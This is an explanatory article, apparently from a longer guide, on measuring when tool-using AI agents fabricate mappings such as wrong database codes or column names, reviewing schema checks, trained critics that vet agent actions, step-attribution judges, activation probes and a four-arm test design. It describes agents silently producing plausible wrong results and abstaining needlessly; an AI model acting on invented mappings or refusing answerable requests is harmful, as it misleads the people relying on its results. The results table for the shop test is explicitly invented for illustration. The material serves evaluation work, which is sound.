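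Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that use only this log. One flags runs in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags runs in which it did but never used the text search or the table extractor. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions and flagged all 50 runs with planted faults. Catching the planted faults was guaranteed, because they left out exactly the calls that the rules check for. Ye and Lin did not measure how well the rules catch an agent that calls the right tools and still gets the answer wrong.

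Knowing that an answer is wrong may not help a model find the cause. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* includes a step that compares a query's result with the reference result and, if they differ, prompts the model to try again. This step repaired none of the 174 queries that ran but returned the wrong result.

### Checking names against the schema

The simplest way to find invented columns is to compare the query with a list of the real ones. SAL does this before the query runs and calculates a score called the Hallucination Index:

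```text
Hidx(S, C) = |{(a, c) in arefs(S) : c not in C[table(a)]}| / |arefs(S)|
```

*S* is the query, and *C* is the database's current list of columns for each table. An alias is a short name that a query gives to a table, and `arefs(S)` is the set of distinct references in the form `alias.column`. The index is the share of these references whose column doesn't exist in the table.

Suppose the shop's agent writes this query, in which `o` is an alias for `orders`:

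```sql
SELECT o.oid, o.amount
FROM orders o
WHERE o.region = 3
  AND o.d2 BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
ORDER BY o.amount DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query has four distinct references, `o.oid`, `o.amount`, `o.region` and `o.d2`. The table has no `amount` or `region` column, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Replacing those names with `amt` and `rgn` lowers the index to zero.

An evaluation should count the queries that score above zero on the index instead of averaging the scores. A query with one invented name among twenty references scores only 0.05, but the database will usually reject it just as it would reject a query that scores 0.5.

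The index also omits references without an alias, so it is undefined for the shop's original query, which has no aliases. SAL's validator finds aliases by simple pattern matching and skips those that come from a query nested inside another. A full SQL parser would fix both problems.

The index checks only whether a column exists, which is its main limitation and one a parser can't fix. It stays at zero if the agent writes `o.rgn = 1` for "North" or uses `o.d1` as the shipping date. In the SAL paper's own example, a query for orders from "the last quarter of 1997" selects October to December. The query gets a perfect score, but the result would be wrong for a company that divides its year differently.

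An evaluator could extend the check to values by adding the codes listed in the manual. This would catch `rgn = 0`, but not `rgn = 1`, because 1 is the code for the South.

### Tracing each value to its source

A provenance check traces a value to its source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the chosen tool, its schema, the argument values, the result and the later steps that used the result. With this record, an evaluator can check whether each argument came from a source the agent was entitled to rely on, which can't be determined from the call's success alone.

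*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this check to train a critic, a model that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. Several models label recorded actions to produce the training examples. One of them, the "Hallucination Checker", must find each argument's exact value in the conversation, the tool results, the rules or the tool definitions. Common sense and typical defaults don't count as support, and the checker is prompted to treat an argument as hallucinated when in doubt.

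Here is how an exact-match check would treat some of the values in the shop example, assuming that a program first splits each query into its parts:

| Value | Correct? | Where it appears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rgn = 3` for "North" | Yes | The manual | Supported |
| `rgn = 1` for "North" | No | The manual, as the code for the South | Supported |
| `order_ref` 5002 | No | The result of the query with `rgn = 1` | Supported |
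| `2026-03-31` as the end of March | Yes | Nowhere | Hallucinated |

The check passes the two wrong values and rejects a correct date. It fails because it looks only for the value, but the fabrication is in the link between the word and the value. The manual contains a 1, but nothing in it connects "North" with 1. A better check would require a passage that supports the whole link, such as "3 = North".

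The checker's instructions are also inconsistent about `damaged`. They accept tool definitions as a source, which would make this value supported, but they also say to reject any value that can't be traced to a user message or a tool result. The user wrote "arrived broken", so under the second rule `damaged` counts as invented even though it is the correct reason. The instructions also treat every argument as required, so the checker would flag a call that correctly left out an optional one.

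Saeidi and colleagues found that critics without special training often reject good actions. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the actions of an agent running on Qwen3-32B, it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the correct ones. Correct actions that it flagged made up 46.8% of everything it judged, and correct actions that it approved made up 24.0%. The larger of the two critics trained with CAST wrongly flagged about 15% of correct actions (11.4% of everything it judged was correct but flagged, and 64.7% was correct and approved).

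These false alarms lowered the agent's task completion. Across four customer service domains, it completed an average of 31.7% of tasks without a critic and 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as the critic. With the larger trained critic, it completed 30.4%, but the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 19.5%. The critics judged whole actions, including the choice of tool and compliance with rules, so these figures don't isolate the effect of checking for invented arguments.

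### Asking a model to find the faulty step

An evaluator can also give a model the full record of a run and ask which step caused the error. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 693 runs by seven agent systems; 443 of the runs ended in a plausible but wrong answer. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would be enough to make the final answer right, much as in the replacement test for reasoning mistakes. Ten annotators identified these steps with the help of the correct answers, while the 13 models saw only the question and the record.

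| Model | Step found, all errors | Step found, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 7.2% |

*AgentHallu* states that the best model's accuracy fell to 11.6% on tool-use errors, but its detailed results show that this figure is the average for the five proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 14.6%. GPT-5 did worse than random choice.

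The models did better when they had to judge each step of the run before seeing the next. This raised GPT-5's overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The test was harder than ordinary use would be because Liu and colleagues removed the easiest cases, which were all the runs on which four models had agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even the annotators, who had the correct answers, initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases.

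It is unclear how well any of these models would detect a fabricated mapping. The tool-use category includes wrong arguments, but also missing and unnecessary calls. If an agent states in its plan that region 1 is the North before writing the query, the fabrication might count as a planning error instead.

### Detecting invented calls from the model's activations

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of the model's last layer, whereas the methods so far examine what the agent wrote. A classifier combines the activations for the tool's name, the arguments and the end of the call to estimate the probability that the call is wrong. It needs no extra output from the model, so a program can use it to stop a call before it runs.

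The classifier's best accuracy was 86%, for GPT-OSS-20B. This sounds better than it is, because 1,824 of the 2,411 calls were correct, so approving every call would have been right 76% of the time. The classifier caught only 53% of the calls labelled as hallucinated. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy was 74%, lower than the 83% from approving every call.

A simpler method, asking the model for the same call three times and checking whether the answers agreed, did better, with 94% to 95% accuracy for all three models in the study. In Healy and colleagues' detailed results, it also found 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's hallucinated calls, compared with 53% for their own method. They argue that their method finds more of the hallucinated calls, but the recall figures they compare for it are averages that include correct calls.

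Repeated sampling can miss a fabricated mapping if the model has a strong prior. The model may write `rgn = 1` every time, and the check treats agreement as a sign that the call is sound.

The labels also cover more than fabrication. A call was labelled hallucinated if it differed from a reference call, so the classifier learned to recognise any kind of mismatch. Errors in the reference calls also produced wrong labels.

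### A real column with the wrong meaning

All of these methods could miss a model's use of `d1` as the shipping date. The column exists, its name is in the manual, and the query returns a real order. The model may make the same choice every time, and a judge that reads the record may not flag it.

The error is easy to detect if someone has recorded that "shipped" means `d2`. A live system seldom has such a record for every request, but an evaluator who writes the requests can also write an answer key that lists the acceptable mappings for each term. A program can then compare the agent's calls with the key.

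### Four versions of the shop

The following evaluation uses a larger version of the constructed shop and 200 valid requests, such as finding the most expensive order shipped to the North in March. The agent attempts each request in three versions of the shop, called arms. In a fourth arm, the evaluator changes one term in each request so that the term matches nothing in the shop.

| Arm | Names and codes | Where the manual is | Right response |
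|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | `order_id`, `shipped_date`, `region = 'North'` | In the prompt | Complete the request |
| In-context | `oid`, `d2`, `rgn = 3` | In the prompt | Complete the request |
| Lookup | `oid`, `d2`, `rgn = 3` | Behind a tool | Complete the request |
| No-counterpart | `oid`, `d2`, `rgn = 3`, but the request mentions a "Central" region | In the prompt | Abstain |

Comparing the conventional and in-context arms shows how much unusual names and codes affect the agent when the documentation is in its context. Qi and colleagues found that renaming the correct tool raised error rates, but they didn't test codes such as `rgn = 3`. Comparing the in-context and lookup arms shows the effect of making the agent fetch the documentation itself. The no-counterpart arm shows whether the agent invents a mapping when none exists. The valid version of each request shows whether the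 agent abstains too often, as in Lin and colleagues' paired questions.

Several details affect whether these comparisons are fair:

- The manual should be equally long in every arm. Otherwise, the unusual names would come with more text to read, and either could explain a difference.
- Wrong mappings should lead to different orders. The shop's six rows already do this for the main errors.
- A guess shouldn't be right by luck. With four region codes, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. By first asking for the query without the manual, the evaluator can find out which code the model usually guesses for "North" and give that code to another region.
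- Every region should have orders in the relevant month, so that a wrong code returns a plausible order and not an empty result.

The scoring program needs a full log of the tool calls and the text each one returned. It should use the returned text to determine whether the agent saw the relevant documentation, because a call to a lookup tool may return the wrong page or cut off the relevant line.

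### Five measures and an invented result

A run is one attempt at one request. Each measure is a share of runs:

| Measure | Runs to count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | At least one fabricated mapping | All runs in the arm |
| Override rate given exposure | A fabricated mapping made after the agent had seen documentation that contradicts it | Runs in which the agent saw the relevant documentation before acting |
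| Lookup-before-action rate | The agent fetched the relevant documentation before its first call that depended on it | All runs in the lookup arm |
| Silent-failure rate | A fabricated mapping led to a wrong call that raised no error and returned a plausible result | All runs in the arm |
| False abstention rate | The agent declined or asked for information, although a supported mapping was available | All runs with valid requests |

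**The numbers in the next table are invented.** They show how to calculate the measures and don't describe any real model.

| Runs | Conventional | In-context | Lookup | No-counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Saw the manual before acting | 200 | 200 | 130 | 200 |
| Fabricated mapping | 2 | 12 | 55 | 44 |
| Fabricated mapping after seeing the manual | 2 | 12 | 6 | 44 |
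| Silent failure | 1 | 9 | 30 | 36 |
| Abstained | 3 | 5 | 10 | 152 |
| Correct outcome | 184 | 170 | 135 | 152 |

The fabrication rate is 1% in the conventional arm, 6% in the in-context arm, 27.5% in the lookup arm and 22% in the no-counterpart arm. Accuracy falls from 92% to 85% between the first two arms, but accuracy alone doesn't show why. Another agent could score 85% in the in-context arm by making 30 sorting mistakes and inventing nothing.

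In the lookup arm, the agent read the manual before acting in 130 of 200 runs, a lookup-before-action rate of 65%. The other 70 runs contain 49 of the 55 fabrications. The remaining six are overrides, where the agent fabricated despite having read the manual. They make up 4.6% of the 130 runs, compared with 6% in the in-context arm. This hypothetical agent's main problem is that it often doesn't open the manual, so putting the manual in the prompt would probably help more than rewriting it.

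The two override rates aren't strictly comparable because the agent in the lookup arm decides when to open the manual, and it may do so more often for requests that look difficult. In the in-context arm, every run includes the manual. For the no-counterpart arm, it is safer to report only a fabrication rate, because a manual that lists four regions doesn't explicitly rule out a fifth.

The silent-failure rate is 4.5% in the in-context arm and 15% in the lookup arm. In the other runs with fabrications, the call raised an error, returned nothing or happened to give the right result. The agent abstained in 18 of the 600 runs with valid requests, a false abstention rate of 3%. An evaluation should report this rate alongside the results of the no-counterpart arm.

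### How certain the rates are

Twelve fabrications in 200 runs is 6%, but another 200 requests of the same kind might produce eight or seventeen. A confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages:

```text
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 200, the interval is (0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%.

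| Rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, conventional arm | 2 of 200 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Fabrication, in-context arm | 12 of 200 | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Fabrication, lookup arm | 55 of 200 | 21.8% to 34.1% |
| Override given exposure, lookup arm | 6 of 130 | 2.1% to 9.7% |
| Lookup before action | 130 of 200 | 58.2% to 71.3% |

The interval is useful even when the count is zero. If an agent fabricates nothing in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.9%. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would base 190 of them on an invented mapping.

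The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running 20 requests ten times each also gives 200 runs, but they contain much less information about how the agent handles new requests. The 18 false abstentions have a similar problem, because the 600 runs reuse the same 200 requests. *Judges Follow the Reference* deals with this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the rate. It draws whole requests and keeps each request's results together, because those results are related.

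### Faulty reference answers

An answer key can contain errors, and these may outnumber the agent errors the evaluator wants to measure. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents load data into a warehouse and transform it into new tables. The audit examined 660 columns that the benchmark had marked wrong in the output of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model diagnosed each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis.

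They blamed the benchmark for 218 of the mismatches, or 33%:

| Fault in the benchmark | Share of mismatches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring too rigid | 23.6% | The agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441, and the reference gave it as 4.41 |
| Ambiguous description | 4.8% | "The 2010 season" in football could be 2009/2010 or 2010/2011 |
| Wrong reference value | 4.5% | The "most influential user" meant people with a reputation of exactly 995, who ranked 306th |

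The two categories of agent error that most resemble a wrong mapping, choosing the wrong data source and lacking knowledge of the subject, accounted for only 54 mismatches. Benchmark faults caused four times as many, and anyone who blamed the agent for every mismatch would have counted these as agent errors.

When Zanoli and colleagues corrected the scoring and removed the columns with wrong reference values, the same agent's success rate on the transformation stage rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. They also showed three engineers 15 columns that still counted as wrong after the correction, and the majority judged seven of them to be right, so the true share of benchmark faults may be higher than a third.

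In the shop evaluation, a program can avoid most such faults by generating the data, the manual and the answer key together. Someone should still run the correct query for every request and check that it returns the expected order. The scoring program should accept equivalent conditions, such as `d2 >= '2026-03-01' AND d2 < '2026-04-01'` in place of `BETWEEN`.

### Ambiguous documentation

If the manual described `d2` as "the date the order went out", one reader might take that to mean the date it left the warehouse and another the date it went out for delivery. An agent that chose differently from the answer key would have misread an unclear sentence, not overridden the documentation.

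Before testing any agent, the evaluator can give the manual and the requests to several people who haven't seen the key. If they disagree about a term, the evaluator should rewrite the manual or drop the request. Zanoli and colleagues did something similar when the reference values for 30 columns looked wrong. They asked three engineers to independently write the correct query for each column. Pairs of engineers agreed on an average of only 57.8% of the columns, so the researchers removed all 30 instead of choosing new answers.

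They kept columns with ambiguous descriptions because they thought agents should be able to cope with unclear requirements. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but in a test for fabricated mappings it would mix fabrication with errors caused by ambiguity. Evaluators studying ambiguity could put those requests in a separate arm and give agents credit for asking for clarification.

### Probing queries counted as fabrications

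An agent that doesn't know what a code means might fetch a few rows with `rgn = 1` to see whether the addresses are in the North. The query may include an unsupported value, but the agent is testing that value and hasn't accepted it. Counting the query as a fabrication would penalize the careful behavior that systems such as *PV-SQL* encourage.

The scoring rules should exclude queries that only explore the data, and count an unsupported mapping when the agent uses it in a query meant to answer the request. They should never treat a refund as exploration, because it moves money.

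Some cases will remain unclear. An agent that queries a table called `orders` and corrects itself after an error may have been testing the name or may have assumed it was right, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which from its messages. The evaluator can report the fabrication rate both with and without these cases. A large difference would mean the result depends heavily on how people interpret the agent's intentions.

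### Errors by the judge

A program can compare most calls with the answer key, but an evaluator may need a model to judge whether a query was a probe or whether a reply counts as abstaining. Even a fairly accurate model judge can greatly distort a low fabrication rate. Suppose 12 of 200 runs contain a fabrication, and the judge detects 80% of fabrications but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It will flag about 10 runs with a fabrication and 9 without one, so the measured rate will be 9.5% when the true rate is 6%.

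If people label a random sample of the runs, the evaluator can estimate the false-alarm and detection rates and use them to correct the total. The corrected rate is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In this example, that is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6%. The correction doesn't identify which runs were misjudged.

Developers often shorten old tool results to save space before passing them to a judge, which can hide the evidence for a correct value. *Judges Follow the Reference* tested the effect by moving the source of a correct value past the cutoff while leaving a wrong value visible. For the four judges tested, the chance of scoring a correct value above a wrong one fell from between 92% and nearly 100% to between 40% and 49%, where 50% is no better than guessing. With the full history, the three judges that could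 take it recovered to at least 98%.

Showing the judge only the passages that contain the agent's value is no safer. When the researchers did this for 59 wrong values, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, because seeing the value in the passages made it look supported. In the shop, the line "1 = South" could likewise lend false support to `rgn = 1`.

A better method was to have a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value before seeing the agent's choice. With this note, the judges' scores in the hidden-source test rose to between 98% and nearly 100%. An evaluator with an answer key can give the judge the expected mapping directly.

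### Familiar public schemas

Models may remember the names in public test databases such as TPC-H, so a low fabrication rate on one of them may not carry over to a company's private database. Remembered names also make the lookup-before-action rate harder to interpret, because the agent may skip the lookup and still use the right name.

Researchers have tried to limit how much models can rely on memorized training data. The SAL team replaced the names of regions and countries in TPC-H with labels such as `Region#2` but kept the public column names. Ye and Lin included a discontinued current sensor among their components because its datasheet was probably less common in training data.

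For the shop, the safest approach is to generate new codes and unusual names for each run and keep the generator private. The conventional arm should keep its familiar names because it measures how the agent performs when its guesses are likely to be right.
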